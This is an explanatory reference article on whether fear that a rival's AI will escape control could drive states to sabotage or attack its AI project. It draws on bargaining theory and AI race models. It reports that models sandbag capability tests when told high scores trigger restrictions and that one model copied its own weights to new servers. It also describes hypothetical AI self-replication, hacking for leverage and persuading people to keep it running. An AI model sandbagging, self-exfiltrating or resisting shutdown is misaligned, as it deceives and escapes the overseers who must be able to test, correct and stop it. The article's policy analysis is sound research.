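# Fear that a rival's AI will escape human control as a motive for preventive action

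## What it means to fear that a rival will lose control of its AI

The fear that a rival's AI will escape human control is a possible motive for one state to threaten, sabotage or attack another state's AI project. It differs from the older fear that a rival will grow too strong, because it can arise even when one state trusts the other's intentions. Suppose state B is about to deploy an AI system more capable than any before it. State A's government believes that B will not attack, and it does not object to B's plans for the system. But A's scientists have followed the system's training and testing, and they expect that B's engineers will be unable to correct it or shut it down once it is running. B's scientists have looked at the same evidence and consider the risk small. Before the launch, A can plead with B, offer help, make threats, or wreck B's data centres.

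The example is hypothetical, since no state is known to have attacked a rival's AI project for this reason. But it doesn't assume that B is malicious or stupid. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that even governments trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds that officials who fear falling behind a rival might knowingly accept a double-digit chance of losing control.

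### Loss of control and related terms

Writers roughly agree that loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared official and expert definitions in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the organisation Apollo Research, and found no consensus beyond that, particularly on whether the operators can ever regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise refers to "no clear path to regaining control". A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines the term much more broadly, to include any system that operates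 beyond its intended scope or departs from its operators' rules. Read literally, that covers many ordinary malfunctions.

Stix and colleagues propose sorting cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. A's fear makes sense only for the bounded and strict grades. B can clean up a deviation by itself, so a deviation would not justify bombing a data centre. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead people to raise false alarms, which could lead to sabotage between armed rivals.

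Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. It can arise even when nobody intends harm, because developers cannot fully predict what a model will learn in training. They sometimes reward a stand-in for what they want, and the system learns to satisfy the stand-in. The system can also generalize incorrectly from its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

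Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but either can occur without the other. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives stays controllable, while a misaligned system may still be controllable if the safety measures around it are good enough. In the usual scenario, then, B must both build a system with the wrong goals and fail to contain it. Stix and colleagues also allow for loss of control through malfunctions that don't involve misalignment, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through sufficient disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. People may also hand over so many decisions that their oversight becomes a formality. Sabotage is poorly suited to preventing this passive form of loss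 of control, because there is no launch to stop.

Some definitions of loss of control require superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Others, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell's, require only a "sufficiently capable machine", so A can fear loss of control without believing that superintelligence is close.

Preventive action is coercion, sabotage or attack meant to stop a danger expected later, whereas preemptive action responds to an imminent attack. If A sabotaged B's data centres for fear that B would lose control of its AI, the sabotage would be preventive even on the night before B launched the AI, because B does not plan to attack anyone.

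### Two motives for stopping a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues cite two cases from the nuclear age in which people contemplated preventive action. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Hendrycks and colleagues present both as responses to a rival's growing power. This is the power-shift motive, the wish to stop a rival's project because the rival will control the result and gain power from it. In the example, A has the loss-of-control motive, the wish to stop the project because the rival may fail to control it.

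| | Loss-of-control motive | Power-shift motive |
|---|---|---|
| What does A fear? | B will fail to control the system | B will control the system and gain power from it |
| Do B's good intentions help? | Little: A already believes in them | Yes, if A can count on them to last |
| Does a share of B's gains help? | It leaves the chance of failure where it was | Yes, if B can bind itself to keep paying |
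| What evidence would reassure A? | Proof that B's operators can correct or stop the system | Limits on B's use of the system that A can verify and that B cannot easily undo |

The "ifs" in the right-hand column come from the commitment problem, which is that a state cannot bind itself now not to exploit greater power later. B may sincerely promise restraint, but a later government of B that has the system may reconsider. In the left-hand column, B's good intentions help only indirectly, by making B more willing to test carefully and accept advice.

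Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state jeopardises the security of all states if it loses control of its AI, and threatens the survival of its peers if it keeps control. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They use the same threat to address both dangers. But reducing one fear can increase the other. Suppose B's engineers find a dependable way to keep the system obedient and prove it to A. A can stop worrying about an accident, but it now faces a rival whose most powerful tool works as intended.

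Such proof would be hard to get. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly recognise evaluation prompts as tests, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. A system that behaves well in tests may therefore behave differently in use. Uuk and colleagues rate this ability, known as situational awareness, "weakly implausible" on the evidence they reviewed, partly because the studies that report it cannot separate a model's knowledge of itself from text it has memorised. However, their review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model to support the view that leading systems can often tell when they are being tested. B's own engineers may therefore be unsure what a passed test means,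 and A's analysts would be even less sure because they are outside the project.

### Why the harm would spread, and why B would suffer too

A would have little reason to act if the damage stayed inside B. The main reason to expect it to spread is that an AI system consists of code and model weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and anyone or anything with the right access can copy both to a computer in another country. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system could spread copies of itself over the internet as computer viruses do, break into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage, or persuade people to leave it running. It could harm people without hating them, as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, for instance by consuming resources they need.

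These arguments concern systems that do not yet exist, and the laboratory evidence for them is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes at least one study in which a model copied to new servers the code and weights that researchers had presented as its own. It also notes that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks. But operators may also connect a system to energy grids, financial systems or cloud platforms, some of which serve customers in many countries. A failure there could reach A even if the system never left B's data centre.

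B stands to suffer as well, and probably sooner than anyone else, because the system would be running on B's hardware, with access to B's networks, against the wishes of B's operators. The common interest in preventing this grows with the severity of the harm. Rendall and colleagues conclude that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, which seems right for the worst outcomes. It is less obvious for an accident that wrecks part of B's economy and goes no further, since a ruthless A might even gain some relative advantage from it.

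Where that common interest does exist, A can help B keep control of its AI. A rarely has this option under the power-shift motive, because a state that fears only its rival's strength has no reason to make the rival's AI work better. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War example, in which the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

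### The hope that abundance will keep the peace

Some writers expect advanced AI to make war less likely by making everyone rich. Rendall and colleagues report the hope that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, citing Eric Drexler among others. Drexler calls the idea "Paretotopian", after the economic term "Pareto-preferred", which describes an outcome that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. He made the case in a London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), and restated it in an essay of the same name (2024).

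Two parties each hold half of a one-unit stock of resources. While the stock is fixed, one party can gain only what the other loses. If the stock grows by 50 per cent and one party takes 90 per cent of the new total, the other falls from 0.5 units to 0.15, so they still have a lot to fight over. If the stock instead grows a thousandfold, a party left with 10 per cent holds 100 units, two hundred times what it started with.

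Drexler then measures benefit by the logarithm of resources, because each further unit is worth less to someone who already has many. With natural logarithms, a party that goes from 0.5 units to a fair 500 gains ln 1000, or about 6.9. If it seizes 900 units instead, it gains ln 1800, or about 7.5, which is less than a tenth more. After growth of only 50 per cent, seizing the same share would have more than doubled the gain, from about 0.4 to about 1.0. The attempt could also fail. If failure leaves the party where it began, an 8 per cent chance of it is enough to make the fair share the better bet in the thousandfold case. In the 50 per cent case, the chance would have to be nearly 60 per cent.

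Drexler acknowledges that resource competition is only one cause of conflict, and that the value some people place on power over others "remains problematic". He maintains that defensive arrangements could keep states secure even with very unequal resources, but leaves the demonstration to other work. His argument therefore addresses only the part of the power-shift motive that concerns wealth.

The calculation is much less relevant to state A. It assumes that the thousandfold expansion will happen and concerns how the parties will divide it, while A doubts that B's system will leave anything to divide. Even if B signed over nine tenths of the proceeds, its engineers would be no better able to switch the system off. The promise may even bring the danger closer, since the wealth arrives only if B goes ahead. A large enough prize could still persuade A to accept the risk, depending on the odds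 and the stakes, but it would not reduce that risk. Drexler does not claim that it would. He treats safety as a separate problem in *AI Prospects*, his series of online essays, in a January 2025 piece on how people could make AI safe without having to trust it.

### How likely experts think it is

Estimates of the risk range from near zero to near certainty. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent or more. Sceptics cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in 2025, doubted that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people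 cannot yet conceive of. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies and called loss of control "weakly plausible". They were rating the quality of the evidence and gave no probability. Their review covers no system newer than mid-2025, so it excludes the AI agents behind the incidents of 2026. In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly wrote in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, that hard evidence did not yet exist, but that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make the risk a national security priority.

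## When an accident risk makes preventive action look rational

Whether a 5 or a 50 per cent risk would justify an attack on B depends on what A stands to gain and lose, and on whether it could do better by negotiating. Political scientists have a theory about this choice, which several writers on AI have borrowed. But the theory deals with states that fear a rival's strength, so it needs adjusting to fit a state that fears an accident.

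### Why states fight over a shift in power

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so it is puzzling that they ever fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the example of two parties who have to divide $100. Each could instead fight for the whole sum, at a cost of $20 and with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each side, so both would do better with any split that gives each at least $31. Fearon shows that such bargains always exist if the two sides know that there is some true probability of victory, do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and can divide whatever they are fighting over.

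Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states might fail to reach the bargain. Each side may have private information about its strength or resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Or the commitment problem may prevent a deal that both would prefer to war.

Preventive war belongs to the second kind. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces it to large, fast shifts in power. To illustrate his reasoning with made-up numbers, suppose two states share a yearly income, a fifth of which a war would destroy for good. The rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 70 per cent chance from next year on. If they fight now, the declining state can expect 70 per cent of what survives, or 0.56 of the present income every year. If it waits, it can get at most the whole income this year. From next year, the rising state will accept no less than the 0.56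 it could expect from a war, which leaves the declining state with at most 0.44. A declining state that cares enough about later years will therefore fight at once.

Both states would have preferred a permanent 60–40 split in favour of the declining one to an immediate war. The declining state would get 0.60 instead of an expected 0.56, and the rising state would get 0.40 instead of an expected 0.24. But nobody could make the rising state honour the split a year later. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. If war destroys a fifth of the income and both states are very patient, bargaining fails if one side's chance of victory rises by more than 25 percentage points.

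Neither state in this example has misread the other's intentions. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. He cites the German leaders of 1914, who feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. The rising state can ease this fear by handing over some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let their rivals make compensating territorial gains.

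In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this theory to AI, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead to threaten their survival. Ordinary promises may not be enough, because the gains from breaking them could far exceed any damage to America's reputation, and because a later government may want different things. Even if the United States would forfeit a large sum of money by cheating, that sum might look trivial after an AI-driven boom. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where adversaries doubt that such a lead is possible, or that the United States would abuse it, since modest reassurance may then be enough.

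MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the best time for a deal is before anyone knows who will win. Both the United States and China should then prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and is pessimistic about avoiding war, because a country with a decisive lead could break its earlier promises and nobody could punish it. The post argues that if the winner could somehow guarantee that it would share the new abundance and leave other countries alone, those countries would much prefer its success to risking a nuclear war. That is plausible as long as the winner controls what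 it has built, but A fears that B will lose control of its AI.

### What a share of the gains does if A can stop B for good

A simple model can separate the two problems. It is this reference's own illustration, with arbitrary numbers, and nobody has estimated the real ones.

Suppose the status quo is worth 0 to A. If B deploys its system, there is a probability q that B loses control of it and A loses D, and a probability 1 − q that B keeps control and A gains G, its share of the new wealth. Preventive action reduces A's payoff by c. Suppose also that B is certain to deliver the share it has promised, which removes the commitment problem and leaves only the danger of an accident.

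If action stops B for good, A ends up with −c. If A does nothing, it can expect (1 − q)G − qD. Action is therefore the better choice when

q > (G + c) / (G + D).

With D at 100 and c at 20, A acts once q exceeds 0.20 if it gets nothing from B's success. The threshold rises to 0.47 if A's share is worth 50, to 0.60 if it is worth 100, and to about 0.93 if it is worth 1,000. A tolerates more risk as its share grows because stopping B means losing that share as well as bearing the losses from the attack. This gives some support to the hope that abundance will keep the peace, even when the fear is of an accident.

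### What it does if action only buys time

It is hard to stop a technology for good. B's scientists would still know how to build the system after an attack, and B could buy new computers. A more realistic aim for A is to delay B in the hope that the system will be safer when it finally arrives. Let the delay cut the risk from q to r and cost A a fraction d of its gains, because they arrive later. The net benefit to A of acting is then

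(q − r)(G + D) − d(1 − r)G − c.

If the delay cuts the risk from 0.3 to 0.1 and reduces A's gains by 5 per cent, A's net benefit is 0 when it has no share, 7.75 when its share is worth 50, and 15.5 when its share is worth 100.

| A's share if B succeeds (G) | Risk above which A acts, if action stops B for good | Net benefit to A of acting, if action only delays B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 7.75 |
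| 100 | 0.60 | 15.5 |

A richer future strengthens the motive for preventive action if A delays B instead of stopping it permanently. Stopping B permanently gives up the whole prize, while a delay keeps 95 per cent of it and raises A's chance of receiving it from 70 to 90 per cent. The larger the prize, the more A gains from the delay.

The reversal depends on the delay being short. With these risks, a larger share strengthens the motive only if the delay reduces A's gains by less than about 22 per cent. If A discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, that corresponds to a delay of about five years. A longer delay is more like a permanent stop, so a larger share again gives A a reason to hold back.

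It also depends on B continuing to share the benefits with a country that has just sabotaged its data centres. When A's share is worth 100, acting would leave A worse off by 70 if B withdrew the whole share. Withholding about 18 per cent of it would cancel A's net benefit. This gives B some leverage if it can tell who attacked it and can keep the benefits from A. B could easily withhold a cash payment, but it would be harder to keep A from benefiting from, say, a published cure for a disease.

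The case for preventive action also assumes that the system will be safer after the delay. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that extra time is valuable only if safety research yields protection in that time, and that nobody knows how productive this research is. Gan distinguishes the danger of keeping a given model in use, which grows every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. Slowing down without learning anything increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged.

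In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent if a lab develops AI at full speed. It falls to 8 per cent under a policy that delays development by up to a year and puts the spare computing power into safety research. That figure assumes the research is only just productive enough for the policy to meet its limits on both risk and delay. If the lab put all its computing power into safety research, the hazard would halve about every 2.9 months, so cutting it from 0.3 to 0.1 would take about five months. Gan based the scenario on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not on measurements. The lab in the scenario also follows a rule that directs its computing power to safety, whereas an attack would give B's engineers time without making them spend it on safety, and might destroy the computers they would need for the research.

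### When A and B clash

The example so far assumes that B deploys its system regardless of the risk. If B instead gains 100 from success and loses 100 from failure, it will deploy only when q is below 0.50. If A has no share in the gains, it acts when q is above 0.20. Between 0.20 and 0.50, B wants to deploy and A wants to stop it, even if they agree on q, because B collects all the gains while A bears some of the losses.

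Here a payment can avert preventive action, as Fearon's theory would suggest. At a risk of 0.3, promising A a little over 14 in the event of success is enough to make it leave B alone. If B pays this out of its gains, its expected value from deploying falls from 40 to about 30, which is still better than the 0 it would get if A stopped it. But the commitment problem arises again, because B would owe the money only after it had acquired the system and the power that comes with it.

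If A can count on a share worth 100, it attacks only when the accident risk is above 0.60. B stops at 0.50 for its own sake, so there is no level of risk at which B deploys and A attacks. A share of 60 is enough to close the zone of conflict if it doesn't come out of B's gains. If B pays A out of its own 100, a third is enough, because B is more cautious when it has less to win, and both thresholds are then 0.40.

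The same goes for delay. At a risk of 0.3, B can expect 40 from deploying at once. If waiting would cut the risk to 0.1 and reduce B's gains by 5 per cent, B could expect 75.5. If B believed these numbers, it would wait without anyone attacking it.

If A's share is credible and generous, a clash in this model requires something else to go wrong. The two governments may disagree about q. If A puts the risk at 0.7 and B puts it at 0.1, B goes ahead and A has a reason to stop it. Or B may be under pressure to race. If B expects to lose 50 by waiting, because a competitor would get there first, it will deploy at any risk below 0.75. Conflict then becomes possible again at risks between 0.60 and 0.75, even though both governments agree about the danger. Raising A's share further would make A more tolerant, but it would not relieve the pressure on B. The competitor could relieve it by promising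 to share its own gains with B, if B believed the promise and feared only being left poorer.

Some writers think that governments that understood the danger would hold back on their own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that a country can gain a decisive advantage from its AI systems only if it keeps control of them, so a high risk of losing control lowers the expected benefit of winning the race. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further, arguing that if superintelligence has a non-negligible chance of starting a war, escaping control or upsetting a country's political system, then the United States and China would both prefer that neither built it, and the remaining problem is trust.

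This depends on how a government values the outcomes, and thoughtful people value them very differently. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting if only the interests of people alive now count. A government of B that reasoned this way and valued success at 900 instead of 100 would deploy at any risk below 0.9. It could do what A most fears even if it shared A's estimate of the danger and wished A well.

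### Why the two sides may disagree about the risk

Fearon's $100 example also shows how disagreement can prevent a bargain. If each party is certain that it would win, each values fighting at $80 and will accept nothing less, but $100 is not enough to give both of them $80. Fearon doubts that strictly rational leaders with the same information could disagree like this. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, he argues that rational people's estimates should differ only if at least one of them knows something that the other does not.

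B's engineers have full test records that A lacks, including the near misses, and they have a reason to keep quiet about them if A might respond with an attack. If A secretly wants to keep B from getting ahead, it has a reason to exaggerate the risk of an accident so that it can present holding B back as a service to humanity. Each side therefore has grounds for discounting what the other says, even when the other is sincere.

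A could instead try to infer the risk from B's behaviour. B would be among the first victims of an accident, so its willingness to deploy suggests that its own experts put the risk below 0.5. But if B is racing, it might deploy even at a risk of 0.7, and A could infer much less from its willingness. Governments may not make such inferences anyway. Fearon writes that he knows of no clear case, in any international crisis, where leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances in a war because the other side had refused to back down.

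The larger difficulty is that experts who have read the same papers still disagree about AI. Fearon finds it entirely plausible that military analysts with the same facts would reach different conclusions about a complicated war, although he classes this as a limit on rationality. Unlike war, loss of control has no record of past cases to argue from. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, while most thought it less likely. They also quote Rose Hadshar's conclusion, from a review of the evidence the same year, that it is hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

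Joint testing and other information sharing could narrow the disagreement over whether B can control its system, but might not make an attack less likely. Powell describes how Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Similarly, A might become more willing to act if it learned that B's tests had gone badly, although the same results might frighten B into waiting. Governments that disagree about their relative strength can also find out who was right during a war, when one of them may still be able to back down. But deployment may be the only decisive test of whether B can control its system.

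People who disagree about a risk can often settle the matter with a different kind of payment, in which the more optimistic side promises to compensate the other if things go wrong. The promise seems cheap to someone who doesn't expect to pay. In the model, if B promised to pay A 50 after an accident, A's threshold for permanently stopping B would rise from 0.20 to 0.40, even if A got no share of the gains. This could work for what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, where B would still exist and have money afterwards. It could not work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect.

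### What the model leaves out

The model sets A's loss from acting at a fixed 20, which leaves out most of what would worry a real government. B might retaliate, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. If the expected loss from acting reached 100, the same as the loss from an accident, A would have no reason to act even if it were certain of disaster. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that cyberattacks might not do enough damage. But they also mention the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war. A would presumably lose less from a covert operation that B could not trace than from an open strike, so the same estimate of the accident risk might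 justify the covert operation but not the strike.

B might also respond by rushing to rebuild in secret, cutting back on testing to make up for lost time, and no longer talking to foreign scientists. If A's share is worth 100, the attack benefits A only if it lowers the risk of an accident from 0.30 to below about 0.18. If the risk rose to 0.35 instead, A would suffer the losses from the attack and also face a higher chance of an accident.

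In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) lists war among the things that could make AI more dangerous. Another is a hardware overhang, in which computing power keeps accumulating during a delay and allows a sudden jump in capability afterwards. McAleese also notes that superintelligence might protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, and that a delay would leave them exposed for longer. The model includes that protection only to the extent that it is part of G.

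Stopping B removes less risk if A is building a similar system. Suppose A's system has the same 0.3 chance of escaping control, and the two risks are independent. Stopping B then lowers the chance of at least one accident from 0.51 to 0.30, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 30, while the losses from acting are the same. B can apply the same reasoning to A, and is unlikely to accept safety warnings from a government that is taking the same risk. A's claim to fear an accident would be easier to believe if it paused its own work first, since a state that only wanted to win the race would not want to give up its position.

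D, the loss that A would suffer, is the hardest number to defend. If D is 10,000 instead of 100, and A's share is worth 100, A will want to stop B for good at any risk above about 1.2 per cent. It is not clear that any number is large enough for human extinction. In his argument for sharing, Drexler measures benefits by the logarithm of resources, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Taken literally, this means that no amount of wealth could compensate A for even the smallest chance of losing everything.

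A might still have reason not to attack at the first sign of danger, because a nuclear war could also destroy it. If A thought an attack had a 5 per cent chance of ending in its own destruction, attacking would make sense only if A also believed it would cut the chance of a fatal accident by more than five percentage points. B's promises of wealth wouldn't affect that comparison.

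## What models of AI races say about rivals who skimp on safety

B's chance of an accident, treated so far as a fixed number, would in practice depend partly on how much time B chose to spend on testing and safeguards. Researchers have built several mathematical models of that choice, which may help A judge whether B is likely to be careless and whether B would take more care if it understood the danger. The payoffs in these models are invented. The models show which circumstances push a developer towards danger, but A would still have to find out whether B is in those circumstances.

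Most of the models assume that careful development is slower. Rendall and colleagues make the same claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all human mental work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the delay an "alignment tax". If care does slow development, the first developer to finish may be one that refused to accept the delay. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

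### Why a developer would knowingly take the risk

The earliest of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. A team gains a lot by lowering s when μ is small, but capability matters more when μ is large.

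The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster for nothing. The two effects balance when

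s = μ / (en),

and teams choose full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Both teams know this. Each could expect 0.5 if both took every precaution and can expect only 0.25 as things stand, but a team that became more careful on its own would mostly hand the win to its rival.

If e falls to 0.5, both teams take every precaution and the risk disappears. So it matters a great deal to A how bad B thinks an A victory would be compared with a catastrophe. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, gives an example of a government that considers a rival's victory and a catastrophe equally bad. In the example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, with human survival at stake. It also thinks that if it holds back,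 there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad whether or not China keeps control, so it goes ahead.

Sharing the gains can help here, though it could not in the earlier examples, where the accident risk was fixed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the Armstrong model a promise that the winner will donate a fraction of the profits to good causes. Losing then hurts less, so the teams behave as if their enmity were lower. Suppose that two very hostile firms (e = 1, μ = 1) pledge half the prize to causes that they regard as only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formulas, their effective enmity falls to about 0.56. The risk of disaster falls from 50 to 10 per cent if nobody knows who is ahead, and from 67 to 45 per cent if everybody does.

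Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from such a clause when the competition is most dangerous. But the players in their model are firms, and they concede that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The commitment problem would be worse between states, because there would be no court to enforce the clause.

### Knowing who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. The table gives the risk of disaster with two teams, calculated from their formulas.

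| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 1 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 | e = 1, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In all three columns, the race is safest when capabilities are unknown. When everyone's capability is public, a leader ahead by Δ can choose a safety level of Δ/e (up to full safety) before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to overtake by taking more risk. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 permits a safety level of 0.8, but a lead of 0.1 permits only 0.2, so two teams that discover they are nearly level will both skimp on safety.

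*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing for a dangerous military technology. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, publishing every state's capability is safer than letting each state know only its own, except in highly "decisive" races, where a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Decisive races are also usually more dangerous. The paper cites earlier work in which a state that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability and so raises the risk.

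All this concerns information about progress, and the teams in the Armstrong model already know exactly how dangerous their work is. A might want inspectors in B's laboratories only to check whether B can control its system, but the inspectors would probably also learn how far B had got. If the two countries were nearly level, the inspection could speed up the race that made A nervous.

It is less clear whether A should worry more when B is behind. In the Armstrong model, the least capable teams take the most risk when each team knows only its own capability. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in human participants, who chose unsafe development more often when they were losing. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. But they were playing a game and could not have caused a real disaster.

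*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a more reassuring result for some rivals. It models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use the risky technology until it has caught up. The paper contrasts these cases with races between highly hostile rivals. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a related model to describe a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides would sometimes keep this pact out of self-interest.

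### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

A simpler kind of model gives each country two options. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war.

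Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and x is 0.25. With a shared cost of 10, the expected payoffs are as follows, with country 1's first.

| Shared cost 10 | Country 2 careful | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 careful** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. Telling them about the danger would not help, because they have already taken it into account. The next case raises the shared cost to 30 and leaves everything else the same.

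| Shared cost 30 | Country 2 careful | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 careful** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

A country that expects its rival to be careful now prefers to be careful too, since 60 is better than 50. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it still prefers to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. The game changes when the shared cost exceeds what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting that cost. This gain is (0.5 − x) times the difference between coming first and coming second, or 20 in this example.

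If the whole shared cost came from accidents, and an accident would cost each country 100, the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma at an accident risk of 20 per cent. If an accident would cost each country 1,000, the switch would come at 2 per cent. A bigger prize raises the risk needed for the switch. If coming first were worth 500, the countries would still be in a prisoner's dilemma even if an accident costing each of them 100 were certain.

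Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that the assumptions needed to justify racing also imply that it is dangerous. The usual case for racing is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But an AI that could defeat every army would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. It would probably also have to improve very fast, since otherwise other states could catch up or intervene, and fast improvement would leave little time to work out how to control it. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states care above all about survival, so winning adds little to what mutual restraint gives them. A government that wanted to dominate others would value coming first more, and might face a prisoner's dilemma at the same accident risk.

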